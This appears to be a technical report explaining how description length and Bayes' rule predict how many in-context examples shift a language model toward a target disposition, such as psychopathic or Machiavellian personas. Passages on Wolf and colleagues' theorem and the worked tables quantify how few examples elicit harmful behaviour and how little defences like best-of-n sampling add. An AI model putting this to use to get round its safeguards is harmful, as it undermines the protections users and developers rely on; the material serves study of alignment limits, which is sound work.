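# Predicting from description length how far a prompt can shift a model's behaviour

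## Background: examples in a prompt, code length and Bayes' rule

Examples in a prompt can change how a language model answers without changing its weights. If a user places a few dozen questions with ruthless answers before a new question, the model becomes more likely to answer the new one ruthlessly too. The question is how many examples such a change takes, and whether that number can be predicted.

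Suppose that the model treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about how to answer. The number of examples needed to shift it to a new way of answering should then depend on how improbable that way of answering was at the start and how strongly each example supports it. Both quantities can be measured in bits.

### Learning from a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and it writes by picking one token at a time according to those probabilities. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine this computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

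Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on a smaller set of texts that show the behaviour they want. Other methods train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward good ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning can either elicit an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. A test before fine-tuning may not show which, because a model can fail it whether or not it has the latent ability.

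In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions that comes from material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, note that the term can include following an instruction, but they restrict it to inferring a pattern from data in the prompt. This report focuses on the same case, where the data are a series of examples (also called "shots"), each usually a question with its answer, followed by a new question.

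The examples shift a disposition, which is a stable tendency to answer or act in a certain way. The default disposition is the one the model shows without examples, and the target disposition is the one the examples point to. A persona is a character the model can speak as, and it can combine many dispositions.

### Putting a number on a disposition

To measure how far a prompt shifts a model's behaviour, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used persona statements from a collection that Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2022. For each item, the model has to answer Yes or No to whether it would say a given statement. A statement for the psychopathy persona might be about doing whatever it takes to get one's way. Each persona has 1,000 items. The answer that fits the persona is Yes for half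 of them and No for the other half, so a model that agreed with everything would match the persona only half the time.

Bigelow and colleagues read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens Yes and No, and used the probability of the answer that fits the persona as their measure. The examples in the prompt looked like earlier turns of a chat, with fitting answers from the assistant. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and averaged over 100 random sequences for each setting. Their main personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism. They chose these because a model gives such answers a low probability at first but can produce them accurately after enough examples.

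The method yields a number between 0 and 1 that can go straight into an equation, but a model that says Yes to a statement about itself may not act on it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' reports about their own behaviour with their reports about AI assistants in general, and found the self-reports largely generic. For behaviours that would be harmful at a high rate, the self-reports were 0.15 lower than the reports about a generic assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead uses questions designed to bring out a trait without asking for it, and a second model scores the free-text replies. This is closer to measuring behaviour, but the score depends on the second model and is not a probability. A persona-statement result is probably best read only as a disposition to answer in a certain way.

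### Code length

The code length of an outcome is the number of bits needed to record it with the help of a predictor. If the predictor gave the outcome probability p, the code length is

−log₂ p.

Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 to three successive answers before seeing each one. Their code lengths are 2, 1 and 0.32 bits, or 3.32 bits in total. Multiplying the probabilities first gives the same total, since 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32. A predictor that learned nothing from the earlier answers and stayed at 0.25 would have needed 6 bits. The earlier answers therefore saved 2.68 bits, and *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) uses a saving of this kind to define a context's value to a model.

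Code length depends on the logarithm of probability because short codewords and high probabilities are scarce in the same way. Codewords are strings of 0s and 1s, so there are only two of one bit and four of two bits. Similarly, at most two outcomes can have a probability of one half or more, and at most four can have a quarter or more. As a result, every probability distribution has a matching code, with short codewords for probable outcomes, and every code has a matching distribution. Grünwald (2004) calls this correspondence the most important observation of *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. A single codeword cannot be 0.32 of a bit long, but *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that ideal code lengths need not be whole numbers, because arithmetic coding can encode a whole sequence with little overhead.

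### Stating the hypothesis, and doing without it

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle for choosing between hypotheses, which Jorma Rissanen developed in a series of papers from 1978 on. It prefers the hypothesis H that gives the shortest total code for hypothesis and data x together:

L(H) + L(x | H).

This is the two-part code. L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(x | H) = −log₂ P(x | H) is the number needed to encode the data for someone who already knows the hypothesis. Grünwald illustrates the code with nine possible coins, whose chances of heads run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Naming one of the nine takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If ten tosses give eight heads, encoding them with the 0.8 coin takes 7.22 bits. Naming the coin brings the total to 10.39 bits, slightly more than the 10 needed to write out the results at one bit each. With 80 heads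 in 100 tosses, the total is 75.4 bits against 100, because naming the coin still takes only 3.17 bits and encoding with it now saves much more than that.

L(H) is difficult to define. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) stresses, the same hypothesis can be short in one code and very long in another, and the crude two-part code gives no rule for choosing between codes. The most general choice would be a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A sequence of 2,500 repetitions of 0001 has a low complexity because one line of code prints it. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another general-purpose language changes the complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can matter a great deal when there is little data.

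A harder problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a second program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeded the second program's own length. The second program would then be a description of that string shorter than its shortest possible description, which is a contradiction. However, the length of any working compression of a string is an upper bound on its complexity.

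The prequential code avoids stating a hypothesis at all. It encodes each item with a predictor that has learned only from the items before it, and adds up the costs:

L(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ −log₂ q(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

The 3.32 bits above were a sum of this kind. Donoway and colleagues explain the scheme with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, and Bob decodes it using the same probabilities. Both then update their copies in the same way and repeat the process for the next answer. Bob ends up with the trained model although Alice never sent it. For in-context learning the update is simpler, because each of them just adds the answer to the prompt. Elmoznino and colleagues show that the total code length equals the next-token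 loss that training minimises, added up over a sequence.

The total code length still includes the description length of what the predictor learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates this part as the area between the learning curve and the loss at which the curve levels off. If the predictor in the small example had levelled off at a probability of 0.8, three answers at that level would have taken 0.97 bits, leaving 2.36 of the 3.32 bits as the estimate for what it learned. For a long time this interpretation was only a heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves for neural networks that the excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, measured against the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

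### Bayes' rule in bits

Bayes' rule supplies the missing code for hypotheses. The prior is the probability of a disposition before the examples, and the posterior is its probability after them. Write T for the target disposition, D for the default and x for the examples. In odds form the rule is

P(T | x) / P(D | x) = P(T) / P(D) × P(x | T) / P(x | D).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds after the examples equal the log-odds before them plus the evidence, which is the logarithm of the last ratio. In terms of code lengths, the evidence is L(x | D) − L(x | T), the number of bits that the target disposition saves on the examples compared with the default.

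If a target disposition has a prior of 0.01, its log-odds against the default start at log₂(0.01/0.99) = −6.63. If the prompt then gives one example whose answer has probability 0.8 under the target and 0.2 under the default, the answer's code length is 0.32 bits under the target and 2.32 bits under the default. The example therefore adds 2 bits of evidence for the target, which raises the log-odds to −4.63 and the target's probability to about 0.039. The switching point, N*, is the number of examples that brings the log-odds to zero, where the two dispositions are equally probable.

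For a predictor that follows this rule, the description length of a disposition is −log₂ of its prior, here 6.64 bits. It is also the most that the predictor can lose by not knowing the right disposition from the start. To predict the next answer, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the dispositions, using their current posteriors as weights. He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, treat this mixture as one form of prequential code. The probability it gives to the whole series of answers is a sum, and P(T)P(x | T) is one of the terms. Its total code length therefore cannot exceed −log₂ P(T) − log₂ P(x | T), which is the two-part code again. However long the series, the predictor pays at most 6.64 bits more than one that had assumed the target all along. (All this needs separate alternatives, such as target and default. If hypotheses vary continuously,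 a prior density at a single point is not a code length until one fixes a precision.)

The averaging also complicates the measurement. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a persona-matching answer equals the posterior of the persona. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) instead let each disposition have its own probability of producing the answer. If the target gives the matching answer 90 per cent of the time, the default gives it 10 per cent of the time, and the target's prior is 0.01, then the probability of a matching answer before any examples is 0.108. Treating this as the prior would give a description length of 3.2 bits, when the true one is 6.64. Both groups estimate the prior by fitting a formula to the whole curve rather than from a single measurement.

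### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

The description length of a disposition is a property of the model before it receives the prompt. The code length of the examples is the number of bits needed to record their answers, and the length of the prompt is its number of tokens. Using one of these lengths in place of another makes a forecast wrong.

A prompt with 50 persona questions of about 30 tokens each, answered by coin toss, has some 1,500 tokens, and its answers take 50 bits to record at even odds. Yet it contains almost no evidence about the persona, because the answers that fit it and the answers that don't roughly cancel. Donoway and colleagues make the same point about training, where random labels take many bits to encode but a model learns almost nothing from them that generalises. They also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. A one-token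 answer can shift the log-odds by 9.6 bits if its probability is 0.8 under the target and 0.001 under the default.

The questions take up most of the tokens, but they add no evidence if they are equally likely under either disposition. Arora and colleagues account for this loose link between tokens and evidence by fitting an efficiency coefficient that scales how much each example counts. In their tests on small models with artificial data, longer examples tended to have a higher coefficient, so extra tokens can help when they are informative.

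The length of a behaviour's name in English doesn't indicate its description length either. The word "psychopath" takes a few tokens at most, whatever probability a model gives to answering like one. Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found a lower prior for harmful personas in the post-trained version. By this measure, post-training had made those personas longer to describe.

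## From description length to a number of examples

### The forecast for two dispositions

Suppose that an ideal Bayesian predictor considers only two dispositions, the target T and the default D, and that the target is rare. The default's prior is then close to 1, so the log-odds start at almost exactly −L, where L = −log₂ P(T) is the target's description length. If the examples are independent of each other once the disposition is given, and each adds d bits of evidence on average, the expected log-odds after N examples are

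−L + N d.

They reach zero at the switching point,

N* = L / d.

The value of d depends on where the examples come from. If someone produces the answers by sampling from the target disposition, d is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between target and default:

d = Σ P(a | T) log₂ [P(a | T) / P(a | D)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the average number of bits per answer that the target saves compared with the default. It is zero if the two dispositions give every answer the same probability, and otherwise positive. Many experiments don't sample in this way, however. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, put only answers that fit the persona into their prompts. Each example then adds the log-ratio for a fitting answer, which is more than the average over all answers.

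Suppose a target has a prior of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits, and gives the fitting answer with probability 0.9, while the default gives it with probability 0.3. The log-odds start at −9.96 bits, and each fitting answer adds log₂(0.9/0.3) = 1.58 bits. Six fitting answers add 9.5 bits, so the predictor needs a seventh to pass even odds. A posterior of 99 per cent requires log-odds of log₂ 99 = 6.63 bits. That is a gain of 16.6 bits from the starting point, which takes 11 examples.

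If the answers are sampled from the target, one in ten will not fit. Such an answer has probability 0.1 under the target and 0.7 under the default, so it lowers the log-odds by 2.81 bits. The average gain per example falls to 0.9 × 1.58 − 0.1 × 2.81 = 1.15 bits, which is the KL divergence. The expected log-odds then pass zero at 9 examples and reach the 99 per cent level at 15. Individual prompts vary around these averages. For example, a single misfit moves the switch from the 7th example to the 10th.

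| Prior of the target | Even odds, all answers fit | 99%, all answers fit | Even odds, sampled answers | 99%, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 24 |

Rarity gives little protection. Making the disposition a thousand times less probable adds 10 bits, so the prompt's author needs only 6 to 9 more examples. The evidence per example matters more. If the default already gave the fitting answer 60 per cent of the time, each fitting answer would add only 0.58 bits, and the switch would take 18 examples instead of 7.

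The KL divergence also differs by direction. Each answer sampled from the default lowers the log-odds by 1.49 bits, while each answer sampled from the target raises them by 1.15. Such a predictor would therefore return to its default somewhat faster than it moved away. All these figures assume that every example counts equally. If evidence grows sub-linearly with the number of examples, the switch comes later.

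### The same number from code lengths

In terms of minimum description length, the switching point is where the two-part code for the target, L(T) + L(x | T), becomes shorter than L(D) + L(x | D). With L(H) = −log₂ P(H), this happens exactly when the log-odds become positive. Up to N* examples, stating the unusual disposition takes more bits than it saves on the answers.

A prequential argument gives the same number and covers any number of dispositions. The previous section bounds a Bayesian mixture's total excess code length over the target at L bits, however long the prompt. This total is the sum of the excess on each example. The excess on one example can be negative, because the mixture sometimes does better than the target by luck. But if the answers come from the target, the expected excess on each example is a KL divergence between the target's prediction and the mixture's, which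 is never negative. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, uses this step to show that the expected excesses also add up to at most L (in his units, the natural logarithm of 1 over the prior). Since none of them is negative, at most L/e can exceed e. With L at 10 bits, at most 20 examples can have an expected excess above half a bit.

This also shows why the switch has to come after about L/d examples. A predictor that kept answering like the default would lose d bits per example relative to the target, or L bits after L/d examples. A mixture can't lose more than L bits in total, so it must have begun to move away from the default by then. It may move earlier, because a third disposition that also fits the examples can outweigh the default first.

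The bound is a loose forecast of how quickly predictions improve. Hutter also shows that the expected number of examples on which the mixture's probability for an answer is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/P(T))/ε². For a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a gap of 0.2, the limit is 172 examples. In the worked example with sampled answers, the gap falls below 0.2 when the target's posterior passes two thirds, which takes about 10 examples. These limits hold on average over many prompts. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* has a version for single prompts that fails with probability at most δ, but its limit on the number of large errors is 1/δ times as high. For a guarantee that holds for 95 per cent of prompts, the limit is 20 times as high.

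### When the predictor is not an exact mixture

The proof relies on averaging, but a predictor could instead pick the disposition with the shortest two-part code and answer as if it were certain. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* compares bounds on the total expected squared error of the two methods. The bound for averaging is the natural logarithm of 1 over the prior, or 6.9 for a prior of 1 in 1,000, while the bound for picking is 1 over the prior, or 1,000. The bound for picking can't be improved in general, as *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* illustrates with a fair coin and alternatives whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. The difference between the methods can matter a great deal when the target has many near neighbours like these, but it hardly matters for two dispositions as far apart as 0.9 and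 0.3, where both methods switch at the same point.

A trained model is also at best an approximate mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the guarantee survives if a model's expected code length on its training distribution is η bits longer than that of the exact mixture. They prove that its total expected excess in a given environment (for present purposes, a disposition) is at most about 1.6 times

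L + η / P(T).

The second term can be much larger than the first. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, a gap of only 0.01 bits over a whole training sequence contributes 10 bits, as much as L itself. Li and Teng show that this term is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose a certain opening series of answers almost never occurs except under the rare disposition. A model could predict at random for a long stretch after that opening with almost no change in its training loss. Averaged over all dispositions, weighted by their priors, the extra loss is still at most η. The forecast could therefore hold well for common dispositions and fail for rare ones, and a test that averaged over many dispositions would not reveal the failure.

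### Dispositions that come in degrees

So far the target has been a single fixed way of answering, but many dispositions vary continuously. For example, an assistant can flatter its users in 20 per cent of its replies or in 70 per cent. A predictor then has to learn how strong the disposition is as well as which disposition it is, which takes more bits.

For a model with k adjustable parameters, the standard result is that the excess code length over the best-fitting parameter values grows as

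(k/2) log₂ N + C,

where C does not depend on N. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give the conditions. The model has to be sufficiently regular, as coin tosses and normal distributions are. The prior over the parameters has to be continuous and positive everywhere, and the best-fitting values must stay away from the edge of the permitted range. (A disposition to give the same answer every time lies on that edge.)

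The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. After m tosses with m₁ heads, the predictor gives the next head a probability of (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1). This probability starts at one half and moves towards the observed frequency. A Bayesian with one particular prior over the bias would make exactly the same predictions. With one parameter (k = 1), the part of the extra code length that grows with m is 3.5 bits after 128 examples and 4.5 after 512. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples adds one bit per parameter.

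The logarithm comes from an error that shrinks as 1/n. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) treat a language model as estimating K parameters from n examples. For a broad class of distributions, they find that the expected excess loss on the next answer approaches K/(2n), in natural-log units, if the examples are on average as informative about the parameters as the new question is sensitive to them. Summing K/(2n) as examples are added gives about (K/2) ln n, or (K/2) log₂ n bits. The excess loss is larger if the examples carry little information about the parameters that matter for the new question.

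A graded disposition thus has no switching point of its own, because the predictor's estimate of the degree simply becomes more exact. But a predictor may have to decide whether the graded disposition is present at all. The evidence then has to pay for both parts:

N d = L + (k/2) log₂ N + C.

In the worked example with sampled answers, leaving the target's rate open instead of fixing it at 0.9 adds one to two bits at around ten examples, which delays the switch by an example or two. With 20 free parameters, the delay would be substantial.

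The same cost makes a Bayesian prefer simple explanations even when its prior doesn't favour them, since a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible data. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, by training them on Markov chains and linear regressions of different complexity. The more complex category can reproduce anything the simpler one generates, so fit alone could not decide between them. Given data from a simple process, the transformers consistently settled on the simplest sufficient category. The researchers found a similar preference in GPT-4 with Boolean functions.

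### A theorem on prompts and behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied this kind of reasoning to harmful behaviour. They write the distribution of a model's text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on the behaviour in question. The theorem needs three assumptions:

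- The weight α is greater than zero.
- When the ill-behaved component writes a text, its next sentence always differs from what the well-behaved component would write by an expected KL divergence of more than β, however long the text already is.
- The ill-behaved component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after any prompt whatsoever.

Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

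(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The first term is L/d in different notation. The other two account for the extra examples needed to go beyond even odds and bring the model close to the ill-behaved component. With the prior and the 1.15 bits from the worked example, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 14 examples, compared with 9 for even odds.

Wolf and colleagues first show that if a prompt is sampled from the ill-behaved component, each sentence raises the expected log-ratio between the components by at least β, so some prompt of k sentences has a log-ratio of at least βk. They then show that the model's expected score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most 2(1 − α)/α times the ratio of the prompt's probability under the well-behaved component to its probability under the ill-behaved one. A log-ratio of log(4/(αε)), which is the sum in the formula, makes this bound smaller than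 ε.

With an added assumption about the variance of the log-ratio, Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long prompts from the ill-behaved component work. This is stronger than proving that one working prompt exists, since that prompt might be impossible to find. They also calculate how much longer the prompt must be to overcome some defences. If the developer samples n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows by only (log n)/β. Choosing among 16 replies adds 4 bits, or three to four examples in the worked case. A fixed prompt that encourages good behaviour adds an amount proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's replies normally come from the well-behaved component at first, so they count as evidence for it and the attacker has to outweigh them.

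The mixture assumption is weaker than it looks, because any distribution can be written as a mixture. It is harder to establish that the components stay distinct for as long as the theorem needs. Wolf and colleagues could not extract components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express a behaviour and used it as a stand-in. They studied agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 per sentence. These figures correspond to a description length of 26 to 43 bits and 7 to 29 bits of evidence per sentence. For agreeableness, dividing description length by evidence per sentence gave about 3 sentences, close to the prompt length at which the model's answers changed. This agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because they used the same stand-in to generate the prompts and make the estimates.

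Wolf and colleagues estimated a β five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the chat model, which complicates the idea that post-training makes a model harder to shift. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, may make a bad behaviour less probable but easier to distinguish from good behaviour. L and d would then both increase, so N* could rise or fall. This possibility means that a lower prior, such as Arora and colleagues found for harmful personas in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, is not enough to show that the switch comes later.

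### Do longer descriptions need longer prompts?

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, derive a bound in which description length measures the structure of a task. They assume that a grammar generates the training text by combining reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating an operation for each item in a list. The operations behind a text form a tree, and the tree's description length is its number of nodes. In their illustration, naming a capital takes two nodes. Each extra node lowers a tree's probability by at most a constant factor, so a short description guarantees a reasonably high prior probability.

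Their theorem concerns an idealised predictor with unlimited training data and capacity. It answers a series of questions about the same task, each time with all the earlier questions and correct answers in the prompt. Averaged over random choices of the questions, its total number of errors is at most of the order of

R_n + D(task),

where D(task) is the number of nodes needed for the task and R_n is the additional complexity of repeating an operation n times instead of performing it once. The argument resembles the one for excess code length. A series of questions and answers could be a meaningless string or the repetition of one operation, and the predictor favours the second explanation sooner if the operation is short. Each error then carries information about the task, so the errors have to run out. If R_n grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls to zero.

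The formula has unspecified constants that depend on the grammar, and nobody knows the grammar of a real training corpus, so it can't give a specific number of examples, such as 7 or 9. It predicts only that complex tasks need more examples than simple ones. Hahn and Goyal tested this prediction on transformers with 14 to 85 million parameters, trained on artificial documents and given 2 to 14 examples of tasks defined by logical formulas. Tasks with longer formulas tended to need longer prompts. Tasks also became harder when the artificial world contained more functions, as one would expect if the prior is spread over more alternatives, but not when it contained more objects. On operations such as reversing a string of ten letters, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 also rose after fewer examples when the task had a shorter formula.

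Hahn and Goyal also found that the relevant description length depends on how the examples present the task. If each example of a two-step task shows the intermediate result, a second theorem bounds the errors in each step by that step's own description length. In the artificial world, even the largest model failed when it had to directly give the result of combining two functions that had never occurred together in training, but the smallest model succeeded when the examples included intermediate results.

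### Where the ten bits come from

The derivation of N* assumes L is known. For a real disposition, someone has to find L, and the obvious methods have problems.

The Kolmogorov complexity of the disposition is not computable, and the constant by which it can vary between programming languages could be large enough to change the result completely. Ten bits is little more than one character of program code, but in the worked example, 10 more bits would move the switch from 9 sampled answers to 18, and 10 fewer would remove the need for examples.

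A trained model at least settles the choice of description language, because the model itself is the code. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a prequential code length is always relative to a learner, and that a complete description of the data would have to include the learner. The same disposition can therefore have a different L in another model.

The training data also affect L. In the ideal case that Li and Teng describe, training draws a task at random and then a text from that task, and the resulting predictor's prior for a task equals the task's share of the training distribution. Simplicity matters only to the extent that simple tasks are more common in the data. A scheming villain would take many pages to describe in full but is familiar from fiction, so L may be small. The rule "answer Yes if the question has an even number of words" is short, but hardly anyone has written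 text that follows it, so L may be large. Hahn and Goyal cite work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that the frequency of terms in the training data strongly affected how well models did numerical reasoning from examples. Developers can also change L deliberately. If they give a family of tasks 1 per cent of the training mixture, the description length of the family as a whole is at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, however rare it was before.

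One also cannot infer L from the behaviour's probability when the prompt contains no examples, because the default contributes to that probability too. In the worked example that probability is 0.3006, and treating it as the prior would put the switch at 2 sampled answers instead of 9. Measuring it more precisely would hardly help. If the target's prior were 1 in 1,000,000, the probability would be 0.3000006, which no practical experiment could distinguish from 0.3006, although the switching point would double.

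A few examples separate the two cases much better. After five fitting answers, the probability of a sixth is 0.417 if the prior was 1 in 1,000 and 0.300 if it was 1 in 1,000,000. If the evidence per example is known, one can therefore estimate L from the start of a curve and check the forecast against the rest. If the prior is zero, L is infinite and the curve never rises.

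## Why next-token training might produce a Bayesian learner

The forecast N* = L/d describes a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, but nobody programs a language model to do so. Training only raises the probability of the token that came next. This may still produce Bayesian behaviour because, for text of a certain kind, the predictions with the lowest possible loss are Bayesian.

Suppose a training corpus has a million documents, each a series of answers. One in 1,000 comes from the target disposition of the worked example, which gives a fitting answer with probability 0.9. The rest come from the default, which gives a fitting answer with probability 0.3. About 590 target documents and 2,428 default documents will begin with five fitting answers. Of these, 531 target documents and 728 default documents will continue with a sixth, or 41.7 per cent of the documents that began with five. A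 model therefore minimises its average loss at this point by giving a sixth fitting answer a probability of 0.417, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave in the worked example. It can do this from the frequencies alone, without an explicit prior. With longer texts, however, almost every opening is unique, so the network can't look the frequencies up, and one compact way to get them right is to compute something like a posterior.

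### Documents with a hidden concept

This argument assumes that the prompt resembles the training documents, but a list of unrelated examples usually doesn't. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether the inference still works when the prompt and training documents differ in this way.

In their setting, a hidden Markov model generates each document. The model moves between unobserved states with fixed transition probabilities and emits a token from each state. A concept, drawn at random for each document, sets these probabilities. For example, biographies tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A predictor that infers the concept from the first few sentences will predict the rest better, so a low loss requires inferring it.

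A prompt might state that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begin a sentence about Marie Curie. Each example follows the biography concept, but a biography would hardly ever jump from "German" to another person's name. These jumps make the prompt improbable as a document and could count as evidence for a wrong concept.

Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Its prediction is then an average over concepts, in which a concept θ has a weight proportional to its prior times

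exp(n r_n(θ)).

Here n is the number of examples, and r_n(θ) is the log-ratio, per example, between the prompt's probability under θ and its probability under the right concept, θ*. For θ* itself the factor is always 1. For any other concept it shrinks towards zero if r_n(θ) settles at a negative value. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if

Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

The sum runs over the tokens of an example and measures how well they distinguish the right concept from θ. The two error terms bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter between examples. If the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the model's most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows.

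The joins can therefore reduce the evidence per example, so a forecast that calculates d from the examples alone may put the switch too early. Longer examples help because they add to the sum but not to the error terms. The theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many examples, so it gives no switching point. It also requires the prompt's concept to be among those in pretraining.

### The GINC experiments

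To test the theory with networks that fit their data only approximately, Xie and colleagues generated GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens in total, from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) on this dataset, then gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of 10 tokens.

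| Network | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% |

The LSTM made far fewer errors than the two larger transformers although its loss was slightly higher. A low loss on documents therefore doesn't guarantee good inference from prompts. (The two larger transformers' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between them may be noise.)

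The mixture of concepts was essential. A transformer trained on only one concept didn't improve with more examples, and neither did one trained on random transitions. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. Xie and colleagues also tried all 24 orders of sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 per cent between orders of the same set.

Arora and colleagues later fitted their scaling laws to models trained on GINC, but GINC is an easy test in one respect. Its five concepts are equally common, so each has a description length of only 2.3 bits, whereas the forecast is most interesting for rare dispositions. It is also uncertain how closely real text resembles such a mixture. According to an explanation of the theory from Stanford AI Lab, real documents are similarly coherent because their topic and format tend to persist. An FAQ page, for instance,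 keeps alternating between questions and answers. This is plausible, but nobody can list the concepts behind a real corpus or give their priors.

### Training as a search for a good compressor

Elmoznino and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a fixed set of concepts. Their starting point is that a prequential code length depends on the learner. A learner with the answers built in could encode them in almost no bits, so the full cost has to include the learner:

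K(D) ≤ L_preq(D; A) + K(A),

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, D is the data and A is the learner.

Their solution is to judge a learner by its total code length on datasets from many different tasks. Memorising the answers to one dataset helps very little, and the learner has to predict well after seeing only the first few items of each. Next-token training already works this way. A language model's weights determine how it learns from a prompt, and its internal activations after reading the prompt represent what it has learned. Since the summed loss is the prequential code length, training adjusts the weights towards a learner that quickly learns to compress new data. By the MDL principle, such a learner should favour simple explanations.

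Elmoznino and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task. In linear regression, the networks had to infer a noisy linear function of three variables. In the sinusoid task, they had to infer the sizes of three waves with known frequencies. The third task came from the game Mastermind, with a secret code of eight digits that could each take six values. The networks saw random guesses, each with two numbers as feedback, and had to predict the feedback for a new guess. For each kind of task, the researchers trained a transformer on 10,000 tasks with 1,000 data points each, then tested it on 100 new tasks.

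The control was a network with the same architecture, trained to reproduce the answer to an example already in its context. This rewards fitting past data but not predicting new data. With few examples, the normally trained network predicted new answers better than the control on all three tasks. The advantage was smallest for linear regression and disappeared with enough examples. In a separate test, both networks fitted a curve to 15 noisy points. The control's curve used high-order terms to fit the noise, while the normally trained network's curve stayed close to the true line or cubic.

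Other results show that the right training objective is not enough to produce a Bayesian learner. Elmoznino and colleagues also trained a conventional network from scratch on each dataset by gradient descent. It did worse than the in-context learner with little data but caught up with more, and on Mastermind it overtook the in-context learner, which had underfitted. One possible reason is that a transformer reads its prompt in a single pass, while gradient descent can continue for as many steps as needed. If a language model underfits its prompt in this way, later examples will shift its behaviour less than Bayes' rule implies.

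They also gave Mastermind to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the rules and a series of examples in the prompt. It had a higher prediction error than the small transformer trained on the game, and even than a baseline that ignored the guesses and used only the frequencies of past feedback. GPT-4o had to reply at once with two digits, so the result covers immediate prediction, not what a model can work out by reasoning. But it shows that good compression on the training distribution need not carry over to a new task.

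The compression argument is more general than the one from hidden concepts, but it supports the forecast less directly, because it doesn't require the learner to have a prior and L is undefined without one. Elmoznino and colleagues see the lack of this requirement as an advantage. They cite Raventós and colleagues, who found that networks trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks behaved as if their prior were broader than the training distribution. If the same is true of language models, a rare disposition could have a shorter description length than its share of the training data implies, and fewer examples would bring it out.

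### The Bayes gap

How close does a trained network come to the ideal? Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split its expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

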